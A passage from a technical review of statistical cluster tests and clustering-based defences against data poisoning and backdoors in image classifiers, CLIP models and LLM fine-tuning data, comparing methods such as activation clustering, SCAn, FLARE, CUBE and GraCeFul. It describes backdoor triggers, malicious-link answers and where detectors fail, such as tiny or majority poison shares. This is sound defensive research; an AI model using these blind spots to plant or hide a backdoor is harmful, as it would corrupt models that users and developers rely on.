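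- The smallest cluster in Chen and Gao's real examples has 15 members, so they don't show how well the test would detect a group of 10.
- The test takes the representation as given. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) covers clusters in a neural network's representation if the network is fixed, but leaves open the case of a network trained on the same data. Activation clustering is such a case.

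Other researchers add randomness instead. *Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization* (2026) splits every number in the dataset into two parts, one for clustering and one for testing. Every example therefore has a cluster label when the test is run, whereas ordinary sample splitting fails because the test examples have no labels. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review, cautions that such methods leave less information for each task and depend on a correct model of the noise. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) adds a little randomness to the clustering itself and reports substantially more power than the non-random tests.

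### Bootstrapping a single cluster

Hennig (2007), in *Cluster-wise assessment of cluster stability*, proposed scoring each cluster separately. The user draws a bootstrap sample, which has as many examples as the original but drawn with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. The user then clusters it and looks for the new cluster D most similar to the original cluster C. The similarity is the Jaccard coefficient, computed on the examples that the bootstrap sample contains:

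J(C, D) = |C ∩ D| / |C ∪ D|

The cluster's score is its average coefficient over, say, 100 bootstrap samples. In the documentation for Hennig's R package, fpc, a score of 0.75 or more counts as stable and 0.85 or more as highly stable. A score between 0.6 and 0.75 means there may be a pattern, but exactly which points belong to it is doubtful. Clusters that score below 0.6 shouldn't be trusted. A cluster counts as dissolved if its coefficient is 0.5 or less, which is equivalent to the similarity cutoff of 2/3 in Hennig's breakdown theory.

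A small group can score badly simply because many of its members are missing. Each example has a 63% chance of appearing in a bootstrap sample of 1,000. For 10 given examples, the chances are:

| Number in the bootstrap sample | Counting each example once | Counting copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 3 or fewer | 3% | 1% |
| 4 or fewer | 12% | 3% |
| 5 or fewer | 29% | 7% |

The group almost never disappears, but it often shrinks. In 12% of bootstrap samples, an algorithm that ignores copies and has a minimum cluster size of 5 can't find the group.

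k-means counts copies, so the number of poisoned examples varies about as much as it would in fresh samples. At a distance of 8σ, where the two best splits tie, roughly half of the bootstrap samples isolate the poisoned group. It scores close to 1 in those and close to 0 in the others, for an average of about 0.5. Going by the earlier figures for fresh samples, the group would reach 0.75 at about 9σ. Meanwhile, if the clean data have one clearly widest direction and no poison, each half of them could easily score above 0.85. A real poisoned group can therefore fail a test that an arbitrary half of the clean data passes.

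The spread of the scores is more informative than their average. An average of 0.5 made up of ones and zeros suggests a distinct group that the algorithm sometimes misses. If all the scores are near 0.5, the cluster has no clear boundary.

### A certificate for one dataset

The same data may also allow another, equally good clustering. *Distribution free optimality intervals for clustering* (Meilă and Zhang, 2021) gives a method that can sometimes prove that no such clustering exists, without assuming anything about where the data came from.

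They represent a clustering by a matrix X, where Xᵢⱼ is 1/nₖ if examples i and j are both in cluster k, which has nₖ members, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying two such matrices entry by entry and adding up the results measures how much the clusterings overlap. The overlap is K if they are identical and lower if they differ. Ideally, one would check every clustering whose k-means error is no higher than that of the one found, and look for the smallest overlap. There are far too many to check, so Meilă and Zhang search a larger set of matrices that includes all the clusterings and is convex, which makes the minimum computable. If κ is that minimum, they compute

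ε = (K − κ) p_max

where p_max is the largest cluster's share of the data. If ε is no larger than p_min, the smallest cluster's share, then every clustering with an equal or lower error differs from the one found on at most a fraction ε of the examples. If ε is below 1/n, the clustering found is the best possible. The user can also allow a slightly higher error, so that the guarantee covers nearly optimal clusterings too.

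There is no guarantee if ε exceeds p_min. This may mean that the data have several good clusterings, or only that the larger set contains matrices that are far from any real clustering. The calculation can't distinguish the two. Small groups make a guarantee much harder to get. K − κ can be as large as 1 with two clusters of 500, but only about 0.01 with clusters of 990 and 10.

A guarantee also holds only for the chosen K and the k-means error. Meilă and Zhang derive a test that extends the conclusion to the source of the data, but they call it overly conservative and not necessarily practical.

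### Why t-SNE and UMAP plots are weak evidence

Many papers use a two-dimensional t-SNE or UMAP plot as evidence that clusters are separate. Both methods are designed to keep each example near its closest neighbours and give much less weight to longer distances, so a wide gap in the plot may not correspond to a wide gap in the original data. t-SNE also adjusts its scale around each example so that every example has about the same effective number of neighbours, which is set by a parameter called perplexity. This makes dense and sparse groups look similar in size.

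These methods can also show clusters in noise. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, plotted 500 points from a single Gaussian in 100 dimensions, and at a perplexity of 2 the plot appeared to show dramatic clusters. A high perplexity may instead hide a small group that is real. At a perplexity of 30, t-SNE considers roughly 30 neighbours for each point. In a group of 10 poisoned examples, each has only nine neighbours from its own group, so the rest have to be clean, and the plot may pull the group towards the clean data.

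An ordinary test is also invalid for a group picked from such a plot, because the analyst chose it by its appearance. The plots are still useful for finding examples to read. Chen and Gao use UMAP only for display and run their tests on the principal components.

### Testing the whole detector

The tests above evaluate a clustering, but the team also needs to know how often its whole pipeline raises false alarms and how often it misses poisoned data, both of which it can measure.

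The first step is to run the pipeline on data the team knows is clean. Suppose the team has 99 clean sets of 1,000 examples and computes the same score for each, such as the separation of the most suspect cluster. If 5 score at least as high as the suspect dataset, the p-value is (5 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 6%. Unlike SigClust, this test doesn't assume that clean data are Gaussian. But the clean sets need the same mix of topics and sources as the suspect data, or a harmless new topic will look like an attack. They also shouldn't overlap much. With fewer sets, the conclusion is weaker. If none of 30 clean sets raises an alarm, the false alarm rate could still be almost 10%.

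Next, the team plants known anomalies in clean sets and counts how many the detector finds. The team should vary the number of anomalies, such as 5, 10 and 20, and their form, from near-copies of one template to texts with nothing obvious in common. Since the algorithm tends to find or miss a group as a whole, the number of runs matters more than the number of planted examples. If the detector finds the group in 45 of 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 78% to 97%. This estimate applies only to anomalies like the planted ones, and a real attacker may write subtler ones.

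The third step is to repeat all of this with different random seeds, numbers of clusters and numbers of dimensions. Ten seeds, four values of K and five dimensions make 200 runs per dataset, and the team can count how often each example falls in a suspect cluster. An example that only one combination flags is a weak suspect. It would be a mistake to flag every example that any run flags, because 20 independent settings with a 5% false alarm rate each would raise at least one alarm on 64% of clean datasets. The team should fix a rule in advance, such as flagging examples that appear in suspect clusters in at least half of the runs, and apply the same rule to the clean and planted sets. If the team uses planted anomalies to choose the settings, it needs new anomalies to measure recall.

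## How well does clustering find poisoned data for classifiers and image models?

Clustering can find nearly all the poisoned images in a classifier's training data when they make up roughly 15% to 45% of the images with the same label. The oldest method, activation clustering, often finds none of them when their share is below that range, and it can flag the clean images instead when their share is above half. Later methods work over a wider range, but most of them need verified clean data, an estimate of how much poison to expect, or a setting that happens to suit the attack.

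### Activation clustering

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to classify any stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign. The attacker adds pictures of such stop signs to the training data and labels them "speed limit". The trained network gives these pictures the same label as real speed limit signs, but based on different features, those of a stop sign together with a sticker. Chen and colleagues reasoned that this difference should show up in the network's activations.

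Chen and colleagues therefore reduce each class's last-layer activations to 10 numbers using independent component analysis, a relative of PCA that finds statistically independent directions. They then split the class in two with k-means. Keeping 6 or 14 numbers gave about the same results. They also tried Gaussian mixtures and DBSCAN, but k-means was faster and more accurate.

One test of activation clustering used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Some images had a small pattern added to the corner and were relabelled as the next digit up. With 10% of each class poisoned, activation clustering reached an F1 score of 99.96%. Clustering the raw pixels in the same way scored 15.8% at that level and 86.4% when a third of each class was poisoned. Activation clustering made no errors on traffic signs and film reviews.

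The likely reason is that the network has to learn to tell stop signs from speed limit signs, and a poisoned stop sign still looks like a stop sign. The network doesn't have to learn differences within a class. To check this, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. K-means separated the poisoned images from the clean ones with an F1 of 99.7%, rather than splitting the class by digit.

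These results date from 2018, and the attacks were fairly easy to detect. Each used a fixed, simple trigger, and poison made up about 10% or more of the target class. On the traffic signs, Chen and colleagues couldn't plant a working backdoor with 10% poison or less.

### Which cluster is poisoned?

K-means also splits clean classes, so Chen and colleagues compared three ways to decide whether a cluster is suspect. They used a poisoned and a clean version of each of ten classes.

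The test that needs the least computation is comparing the clusters' sizes. Clean classes often split fairly evenly, but two of them split 70/30. The warning-sign class, which was 30% poisoned, split 71/29. Size alone therefore can't distinguish a heavily poisoned class from a clean one that splits unevenly.

Another option is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b its average distance to the members of the other cluster. The point's score is

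(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the clustering's score is the average over all points. The clean classes scored 0.07 to 0.11 and the poisoned ones 0.09 to 0.33. The warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison, even though k-means had separated the poisoned signs perfectly. A low silhouette score therefore doesn't show that a class is clean.

The most reliable check was to retrain without the suspect cluster and then classify the removed examples with the new network. Chen and colleagues divided the number of examples that received their current label by the number that received the most common other label. This ratio was at most 0.13 for the poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for the clean ones. The check needs a new training run for each suspect cluster or group of clusters, and it relies on the poisoned labels being wrong. In a clean-label attack, where the attacker adds a trigger to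 images but keeps their correct labels, the new network would probably assign those same labels.

A person can also inspect the clusters. In the film reviews, the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse" at the end of positive reviews labelled as negative. The smaller cluster held 479 of 5,277 reviews, and its main topics included the signature, "good" and "fun". The last two are odd for negative reviews.

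### When the share of poison changes

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, tested activation clustering on MNIST with different amounts of poison. They repeated each test with ten different target classes. One of their measures was the AUC, the chance that a random poisoned example gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. An AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 is a ranking that is exactly backwards. These are the results for a 3 × 3 pixel trigger with false labels:

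| Poisoned share of the target class | AUC | Recall at a fixed cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.563 | 0% |
| 5% | 0.628 | 10% |
| 9.6% | 0.757 | 40% |
| 13.4% | 0.958 | 79% |
| 18.6% | 0.997 | 99% |
| 35.9% | 0.998 | 0% |
| 55% | 0.001 | 0% |

Recall is averaged over the ten target classes, and it rises in steps that match success in about one, four, eight and ten classes. So k-means probably found nearly all the poison in some classes and none in the others, as expected when two ways of splitting the data fit almost equally well.

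At 35.9% poison, the clustering was almost perfect, but recall was zero because Guo and colleagues had used clean data to set one cutoff for cluster size, and the poisoned cluster was too large to fall below it. At 55%, the clean images formed the smaller cluster, so the method ranked them as more suspicious than the poisoned ones. This reversal doesn't always happen, and on traffic signs with 55% poison the AUC was still 0.87.

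The 40% recall with 9.6% poison is far below what Chen and colleagues found on the same digits with 10%. One possible reason is that they took the poison for each class from a single other digit, while Guo and colleagues took it from all the other classes, which may have made the poisoned group less compact. The networks also differed.

Clean-label poison was harder to find. The AUC was 0.53 at 9.6% poison and reached 0.96 only at 26%. But such attacks are also harder to carry out. At 9.6%, the backdoor worked in only three of the ten target classes.

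### Scoring examples along one direction

Spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry introduced in 2018, doesn't divide a class into clusters. It finds the direction v along which the class's activations vary most, and gives each example the score

((r − m) · v)²

where r is the example's activation vector and m is the class average. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores. The method needs no clean data, but the defender has to supply an upper limit on the share of poison, and the usual rule removes 1.5 times that share. If the limit is 10% and only 2% of the class is poisoned, the method removes 15% of the class, and at most 13% of the removed examples are poisoned. If the true share is more than 1.5 times the limit, some poison has to remain.

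The visibility threshold for PCA applies here too. In a class of about 5,000 images with 512 activations each, 5% poison becomes visible at a shift of about 2.6 standard deviations if the clean activations vary equally in all directions. Activations from real images vary more in some directions than in others, and this ordinary variation can hide the shift. Suppose the clean activations have a variance of 10 in one direction and 1 in all the others, and the poison shifts 5% of the class by 6 in one of the low-variance directions. The variance in that direction rises to only 2.7, which is still below 10, so the spectral signatures method scores the examples along the wrong direction.

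SPECTRE, which Hayase, Kong and colleagues published in 2021, addresses this problem. It estimates the covariance of the clean examples with a method that limits the influence of outliers, then rescales the data so that clean variation is about equal in all directions. In the example above, the poisoned direction would have a variance of about 2.7 and the others about 1. Ordinary whitening would hide the poison. SPECTRE also needs no clean data, but Guo and colleagues note that it too assumes a known upper limit on the share of poison. If that limit is too low, the covariance estimate may include some of the poison.

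### One group or two?

SCAn, which Tang, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, models each representation as the typical representation of its class plus some variation. It assumes that this variation has the same distribution in every class, so the defender can estimate normal variation from clean examples of many classes at once. For each class, SCAn then tests whether two typical representations explain the data significantly better than one. If they do, it splits the class in two and treats the smaller part as poisoned.

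This resembles choosing between one and two Gaussian components with a shared covariance. Because the covariance is shared, the method doesn't have to estimate a separate one for a small poisoned group, but it needs a set of clean data and assumes that less than half of the class is poisoned.

In the MNIST tests by Guo and colleagues, SCAn found 21% of the poisoned images when they made up 2.5% of the class, 70% at 5%, and 99% at 9.6%. At 55%, it flagged the clean images and had an AUC near zero, like activation clustering. SCAn also fails against triggers that differ from image to image, perhaps because these make the poisoned images vary in ways that the clean ones do not. It can also be slow, and ran for more than seven days on data with 9,216 numbers per example.

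### Testing what a cluster does to the network

Cluster size doesn't reliably show whether a cluster is poisoned, so some methods test the cluster's effect on the network. Cluster impurity, for example, fits a Gaussian mixture to each class, choosing the number of clusters with BIC, and then blurs the images in each cluster. If the network then assigns many of them to a different class, the blur has probably removed a trigger. This method needs no clean data and can work even when more than half of a class is poisoned. But its performance depends heavily on the trigger. Its average AUC was 0.96 for the 3 × 3 pixel trigger with false labels and 0.18 for a smooth brightness gradient, which survives blurring.

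Guo and colleagues' own method, CCA-UD, needs a small clean sample from each class. For every class in the training data, it follows these steps:

1. Reduce the activations to two dimensions with UMAP and cluster them with DBSCAN. Flag any outliers.
2. Return to the full activations and subtract the average of the clean sample from the average of each cluster.
3. Add this difference to the activations of clean examples from the other classes.
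4. Flag the cluster if the network now assigns most of those examples to the class under test.

If a cluster is poisoned, the difference should contain the features of the trigger, which push other images into the target class. The difference for a clean cluster should be small and have little effect. The method can therefore accept several clean clusters in one class without assuming which cluster is smaller.

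In the same MNIST tests, CCA-UD found 91% of the poison at a share of 2.5% and at least 98.9% at all higher shares, including 55%. Guo and colleagues had set its cutoff to flag about 5% of clean images, which produces many false alarms if only one class contains poison. With 60,000 clean digits and about 154 poisoned ones, CCA-UD would flag about 140 poisoned images and 3,000 clean ones, a precision of under 5%.

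Even the smallest share of poisoned data in these tests is many more than the 10 poisoned examples in the running example. Guo and colleagues required 20 points for a dense region, so CCA-UD could catch an isolated group of 10 only as outliers.

### Grouping data by its effect on training

In *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021) group examples by whether training on some of them helps a network classify the others. Two sets are incompatible if adding either one to the training data doesn't improve performance on the other. Clean and poisoned images should be incompatible, because learning that a patch means "bird" doesn't help a network recognise real birds.

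To measure how well a set fits together, one trains a network on a random part of it, such as a quarter or a half, and computes the error on the whole set. Jin and colleagues proved that if the clean and poisoned examples are completely incompatible, the smallest subset with the lowest possible error contains only one kind. Trying every subset is impossible, so they use an approximation that trains on a sample, keeps the examples with the lowest loss, and repeats this while keeping fewer and fewer examples. It then sets the final group aside and starts again on the rest.

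This gives several groups but doesn't show which are clean. To decide, the defender trains a network on each group and tests it on every group. The network votes for a group if it misclassifies fewer than half of that group's examples. Each network's vote is weighted by the size of the group it was trained on, and a group counts as clean if it gets more than half of the total weight. The method needs no data known to be clean, but poison must make up less than half of the dataset, or the poisoned groups could outvote the clean ones.

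Jin and colleagues tested 165 combinations of attack, class and amount of poison on small photographs and traffic signs. They counted a defence as successful if, after filtering and retraining, the attack worked less than 1% of the time. In most cases, the amount of poison was a percentage of the class from which the attacker took the images:

| Amount of poison | Successful defences |
|---|---|
| 5% | 50 of 55 |
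| 10% | 48 of 55 |
| 20% | 36 of 55 |

The method therefore got worse as the amount of poison grew, whereas activation clustering improves with more poison up to a point. The method did worst on photographs marked with small symbols such as a copyright sign, where it succeeded in 12 of 24 cases overall and in one of the eight cases with 20% poison.

In a separate comparison on 24 cases with simple patches, incompatibility clustering succeeded in 22. The best of the alternatives, which were spectral signatures, activation clustering and a method that repeatedly removes examples with high loss, succeeded in only five. Incompatibility clustering lowered accuracy on clean photographs from about 93% to 91%.

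### Using every layer

Most of these methods use a single layer, usually one near the end of the network. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) found in *FLARE* that the layer in which poisoned and clean images separate depends on the attack, so FLARE collects information from all the hidden layers. For each filter, it takes the activation that is least probable given the filter's usual mean and variance. It then reduces the combined list with UMAP, clusters all classes together with HDBSCAN, and splits the data into two main groups.

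FLARE treats the more stable group as poisoned, where stability is the range of density levels over which a group stays in one piece. Images with the same trigger should form a compact group that stays together, while clean images break up by class. To stop clean classes from separating too early, FLARE drops the last layers one by one until the larger group is stable enough. It needs no clean data and sets no explicit limit on the share of poison, but it assumes that the poisoned group is the more stable one.

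Hou and colleagues tested 22 attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with 10% of the dataset poisoned. The attacks differed in how they relabelled the poisoned images:

| New label | Recall, activation clustering | Recall, FLARE |
|---|---|---|
| One target class | 90–100% in six attacks, 0% in two | 98–100% |
| The next class in order | 0–0.04% | 96–100% |
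| A random class | 0–0.7% | 81–100% |

FLARE flagged at most 0.3% of the clean images in these tests. Against attacks that used the next class or a random one, activation clustering flagged about 10% of the clean images and almost no poison. Deleting everything it flagged would have raised the poisoned share of the dataset from 10% to about 11%.

The attacks on a single target class may also have been a hard test for activation clustering. When 10% of a dataset with ten equal classes is poisoned, the poisoned data makes up about half of the target class, which is the most the method can handle.

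FLARE also did well with less poison. Hou and colleagues tested it against five attacks with 2% to 10% of the dataset poisoned, and report recall close to 100% and false positive rates near zero throughout. But even 2% of this dataset is 1,000 images.

FLARE is sensitive to the setting that decides when the larger group is stable enough. With values from 0.01 to 0.03, it made almost no errors on five attacks. At 0.04, the false positive rate for one attack jumped from 0% to 34%, and at 0.05, the rate for another jumped to 41%. The higher value probably makes FLARE choose a different set of layers, which changes the clustering all at once. A defender who doesn't know which images are poisoned may not notice. On a clean version of a larger dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, FLARE flagged 2.9% of the images with its default settings.

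### Judging the model instead of the data

*BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) looks for backdoors in a finished model. It mixes the internal representations of two classes in different proportions and finds the point at which the model is equally likely to choose either class. A backdoor should make this balance point abnormal. A trigger that works on any image needs only a small share of the mixture to change the model's choice, while one designed for a particular image loses its influence over other images.

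BARBIE starts from the model and searches for representations that strongly favour one class over the rest, so it doesn't need examples that contain the trigger. It then compares every pair of classes and combines the results into several measures of abnormality.

Zhang and colleagues report that BARBIE is good at detecting triggers that work on all images, on one class or on single images, including in attacks designed to make poisoned representations look like clean ones. They also tested it on models with many classes and on vision transformers. But BARBIE tests the model as a whole, so a team that wants to clean its training data needs another method to find the poisoned examples.

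### Image-text data without classes

Large image-text datasets have captions instead of class labels, so methods that cluster one class at a time don't apply directly. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) studied CLIP, which trains models to give an image and its caption similar representations. Poisoning 0.01% of the data can be enough to plant a backdoor in such a model.

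They tested local outlier scores, which don't require clusters. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, draws random batches of 2,048 examples, and compares each image's representation with its nearest neighbours in the batch. The simplest score is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, with k = 16 by default. Another, the simplified local outlier factor or SLOF, divides that distance by the same distance for each of the neighbours and averages the results:

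SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σₒ distₖ(q) / distₖ(o)

Here q is the image under test, o runs over its k nearest neighbours, and distₖ is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. A high score means q lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do.

These scores rely on poison being a small share of the data. Poisoned images resemble each other and lie far from the clean data, so they would form a compact cluster in the full dataset. But if 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a batch contains only 0.2 poisoned images on average, so a poisoned image usually has no similar images in its batch and looks isolated. The defender needs no clean reference set, but most of the data near each clean image must also be clean.

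Huang and colleagues then increased the amount of poison, using a small patch as the trigger. They also tested local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. The table gives the AUC for each score:

| Poison in the dataset | Distance to k-th neighbour | SLOF | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| 0.1% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
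| 1% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.003 |
| 10% | 0.954 | 0.630 | 0.012 |
| 10%, with k = 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

When 10% of the images are poisoned, a batch contains about 205 poisoned images. The 16 nearest neighbours of a poisoned image can all be poisoned, so the image no longer looks isolated. With k = 256, the neighbourhood has to extend beyond the poisoned group, and detection works again.

LID fails more dangerously. An isolated image's neighbours are all at roughly the same distance, so their number rises suddenly at that distance and LID is high. If all the nearer neighbours lie at 95% of the distance to the farthest one, the standard estimate is about 20. A few other poisoned images nearby make the distances vary much more. If half the neighbours lie at a tenth of the largest distance and the rest are close to that distance, the estimate falls below 1.

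The score's ordering is therefore almost completely reversed at 1% poison and exactly reversed at 10% with k = 256. An AUC of 0.000 means that LID separates the two kinds of image perfectly, but a defender who removes the highest-scoring images keeps all the poison. The defender could remove the lowest-scoring images instead, but would need to know roughly how much poison there is.

Results also depend on the type of model and attack. SLOF had an AUC of at least 0.97 for all the attacks in the main test with a ResNet-50 image model, but its AUC fell to 0.71 for a clean-label attack with a vision transformer. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with ResNet-50 and then training any model on it.

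Even a detector with an excellent AUC raises many false alarms when poison is this rare. For the patch attack at a 0.01% poisoning rate, SLOF flagged 0.25% of the clean images when its cutoff was set to catch 95% of the poisoned ones. In the dataset of about 2.3 million image-text pairs, it would catch about 220 poisoned images and flag about 5,700 clean ones, for a precision of about 4%.

False alarms matter less if the team can spare some data. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores on a variant of SLOF and retrained the model. The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%. Two other attacks still succeeded 10% and 15% of the time. Computing the scores takes about 15 minutes on four graphics processors, but training the first model takes around 100 processor-hours.

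Some of the removed data was useless anyway, such as placeholders for images that are no longer available. The images that the detector scored highest in the original dataset also included similar pictures of birthday cakes, all with the same caption, which appeared 798 times. Huang and colleagues don't think an attacker planted them, but the pictures had still created a backdoor. When the researchers recovered a trigger pattern from the trained model and added it to ordinary photographs, the model matched 92% of them to the birthday cake caption.

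## How well does clustering work on fine-tuning data for language models?

Clustering can find almost all the poisoned examples in a language model's fine-tuning data when they make up about 10% of it and all teach the model the same malicious ending. How many clean examples it also discards depends heavily on the representation. In one comparison, clustering hidden states discarded 9% to 48% of the clean examples, while clustering gradients discarded none. Both methods fail when most of the data is poisoned, and both discard clean examples when none of the data is poisoned.

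Fine-tuning data usually has no class labels. Each example is a prompt with a free-form answer, so a filter has to cluster the whole dataset at once, whereas most of the image methods could examine one class at a time.

### CUBE

In 2022, Cui, Yuan and colleagues, in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, introduced CUBE, a filter for text classifiers. It works in four steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data and record its last hidden state for each example, which is the list of numbers from which the model computes its output.
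2. Reduce these lists to 10 dimensions with UMAP.
3. Cluster them with HDBSCAN.
4. For each label, keep the largest cluster and drop everything else.

The last step assumes that poisoned examples are in the minority and that the clean examples with a given label form a single cluster.

Cui and colleagues tested CUBE on BERT, a small language model, with 6,920 film reviews, 10% of them poisoned. Four attacks succeeded 77% to 100% of the time without a defence and 16% to 46% of the time with CUBE. This is close to the best possible result, because the attacks still succeeded 12% to 32% of the time when the researchers removed every poisoned review by hand. The altered test reviews cause errors even in a clean model. CUBE lowered accuracy by about one percentage point at most.

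Question-answering data has no labels, so step 4 presumably keeps one cluster from the entire dataset.

### GraCeFul

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, cluster gradients instead of hidden states. They reasoned that a backdoor is a simple rule, such as adding the same link to every answer, and that a network learns it differently from the varied answers in clean data. Their method, GraCeFul, needs no training run on the suspect data:

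1. For each example, compute the gradient for the model's output layer, which turns the last hidden state into a score for every possible next token.
2. Apply a two-dimensional cosine transform, which rewrites the gradient as a sum of waves, and keep the lowest frequencies.
3. Reduce the result to 32 numbers with PCA.
4. Split the examples into two groups by hierarchical clustering, using the angle between their lists of numbers to measure similarity.
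5. Discard the smaller group.

For Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the gradient in the first step has about 131 million numbers per example. The second step keeps one in 64, or about 2 million.

The cosine transform may work here mainly as a fixed way of compressing the gradient. Low frequencies capture broad shapes in a photograph because neighbouring pixels are related, but a network's hidden dimensions have no natural order.

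Which layer the gradients come from matters much more than the clustering algorithm. On one dataset, Wu and colleagues tried k-means and spectral clustering in place of hierarchical clustering, and all three methods reduced the attacks' success rate to zero. When they took the gradients from the first layer instead of the last, the attacks still succeeded 60% to 99% of the time.

### A comparison on four datasets

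In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared CUBE and GraCeFul with their new method, GradSentry. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four question-answering datasets, one with 3,401 training examples (WebQA) and three with 5,000 each. In the main tests, 10% of the examples had a trigger in the prompt and an answer that invited the user to click a malicious link. The trigger was a set of rare "words" such as "cf" and "mn", a sentence about a 3D movie, a pair of words in different parts of the prompt, or a rewrite in the style of the Bible.

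These are the ranges over the four triggers:

| Dataset | CUBE recall | CUBE F1 | GraCeFul recall | GraCeFul F1 | GradSentry recall | GradSentry F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 49–53% | 89–90% | 94–95% | 100% | 70–73% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 37–40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8–99.9% |
| CoQA | 98–100% | 31–50% | 99–100% | 99.5–100% | 100% | 99.6–99.7% |
| NQ | 100% | 35–71% | 98–99.6% | 99–99.8% | 100% | 97–98% |

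GraCeFul's recall and F1 imply 100% precision in all 16 tests. On WebQA it missed 35 to 39 of the 340 poisoned examples, but these were too few to plant a working backdoor. The fine-tuned model never produced the malicious ending in the tests.

Zhao and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, which is often a reason for caution. Two of the researchers had also worked on GraCeFul, so it probably got a fair trial. CUBE is at more of a disadvantage because its designers built it for classifiers.

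### Most of CUBE's false alarms have nothing to do with the attack

CUBE's F1 is low because it flags many clean examples. On FreebaseQA with rare-word triggers, its recall was 100% and its F1 was 39.7%, which implies a precision of about 25% (when recall is 100%, precision equals F1/(2 − F1)). CUBE flagged about 2,020 examples, of which 500 were poisoned. The other 1,520 were 34% of the clean data.

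The same calculation for the other tests gives the share of clean examples that CUBE flagged. The last column comes from a separate test in which Zhao and colleagues ran the filters on data without any poison:

| Dataset | Rare words | Sentence | Word pair | Bible style | No poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 20% | 20% | 23% | 20% | 21% |
| FreebaseQA | 34% | 34% | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| CoQA | 44% | 22% | 48% | 44% | 43% |
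| NQ | 9% | 9% | 35% | 42% | 9% |

On WebQA and FreebaseQA, CUBE discards about the same share of clean examples with or without an attack. The discarded examples probably belong to ordinary groups outside the largest cluster. Wu and colleagues plotted the hidden states for FreebaseQA and saw two clusters of clean examples. A rule that keeps only the largest cluster has to discard one of them.

The other two datasets show how unstable clustering can be. On NQ, changing the trigger in a tenth of the data raised the share of clean examples flagged from 9% to 42%. This is probably because HDBSCAN sometimes joins two large groups of clean examples and sometimes separates them. CUBE also trains a model on each version of the data, so the hidden states of the clean examples change too.

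Wu and colleagues had earlier run CUBE on NQ with a slightly shorter version of the sentence trigger. Their F1 was 25%, which means that CUBE flagged about 66% of the clean examples. In the later paper, the F1 was 71%, which corresponds to about 9%. The two groups also fine-tuned different parts of the model, so the difference may not be due to the trigger's wording. GraCeFul's F1 was 99.8% in both papers. It computes its gradients before any fine-tuning, which removes one source of variation.

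Changing the model can have a similar effect. When Wu and colleagues replaced Llama-2-7B with Vicuna-7B, a model derived from the Llama family, CUBE's F1 for the sentence trigger on WebQA fell from 50% to 24%. The share of clean examples it flagged rose from about 22% to 72%.

### A perfect filter with nothing to find

Like activation clustering, GraCeFul splits the data into two clusters even when none of it is poisoned. Zhao and colleagues found that, on clean data, it discarded 4% of FreebaseQA, 8% of NQ, 22% of CoQA and 48% of WebQA.

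The size of the discarded group doesn't reliably reveal this problem. GraCeFul discarded 417 of 5,000 examples from the clean NQ data, which would not surprise a team that expected about 10% poison. Precision on poisoned data can't reveal the problem either, because it was 100% on all four datasets. The team could instead read some of the discarded examples or run the comparison with clean datasets described earlier.

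### More poison, less poison, fewer examples

Zhao and colleagues also varied the share of poison from 1% to 90% and averaged the results over all datasets and triggers. When more than half the examples were poisoned, the average F1 of CUBE and GraCeFul fell to 50% or less. Flagging every example would have given an F1 of at least 67%. Both methods treat the larger group as clean, so they tend to keep the poison when it is in the majority. A large mixed dataset is unlikely to be mostly poison, but a single contributor's file could be, which matters if a team filters each file separately.

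Wu and colleagues found a milder problem in an earlier test on WebQA. GraCeFul stopped the attack at every share of poisoned data they tried, but the model's accuracy on clean questions fell sharply once that share exceeded 30%. They attribute the drop to having fewer clean examples left for training.

Both clustering methods also did poorly when only a small share of the data was poisoned. At shares of 5% or less, GradSentry had an average F1 of 82%, well above the other two. The smallest share tested, 1%, was 34 poisoned examples in WebQA and 50 in each of the other datasets, and a group of 10 would be harder to cluster.

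Reducing the number of examples also caused problems. Neither CUBE nor GraCeFul could run on the smallest samples of FreebaseQA, and their results were unstable on slightly larger ones. This is partly because PCA cannot produce 32 dimensions from fewer than 32 examples, and UMAP and HDBSCAN need enough examples to form neighbourhoods and clusters. Even when there are enough examples for the methods to run, chance directions in a small sample can hide the poisoned group, as they do in high-dimensional data generally.

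### Scoring each example by its own gradient

GradSentry gives each example a score that does not depend on the other examples. It takes part of the output-layer gradient and finds its 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆, which measure how strongly the gradient acts in different directions. It then turns them into shares and computes their entropy:

pⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆)

score = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16

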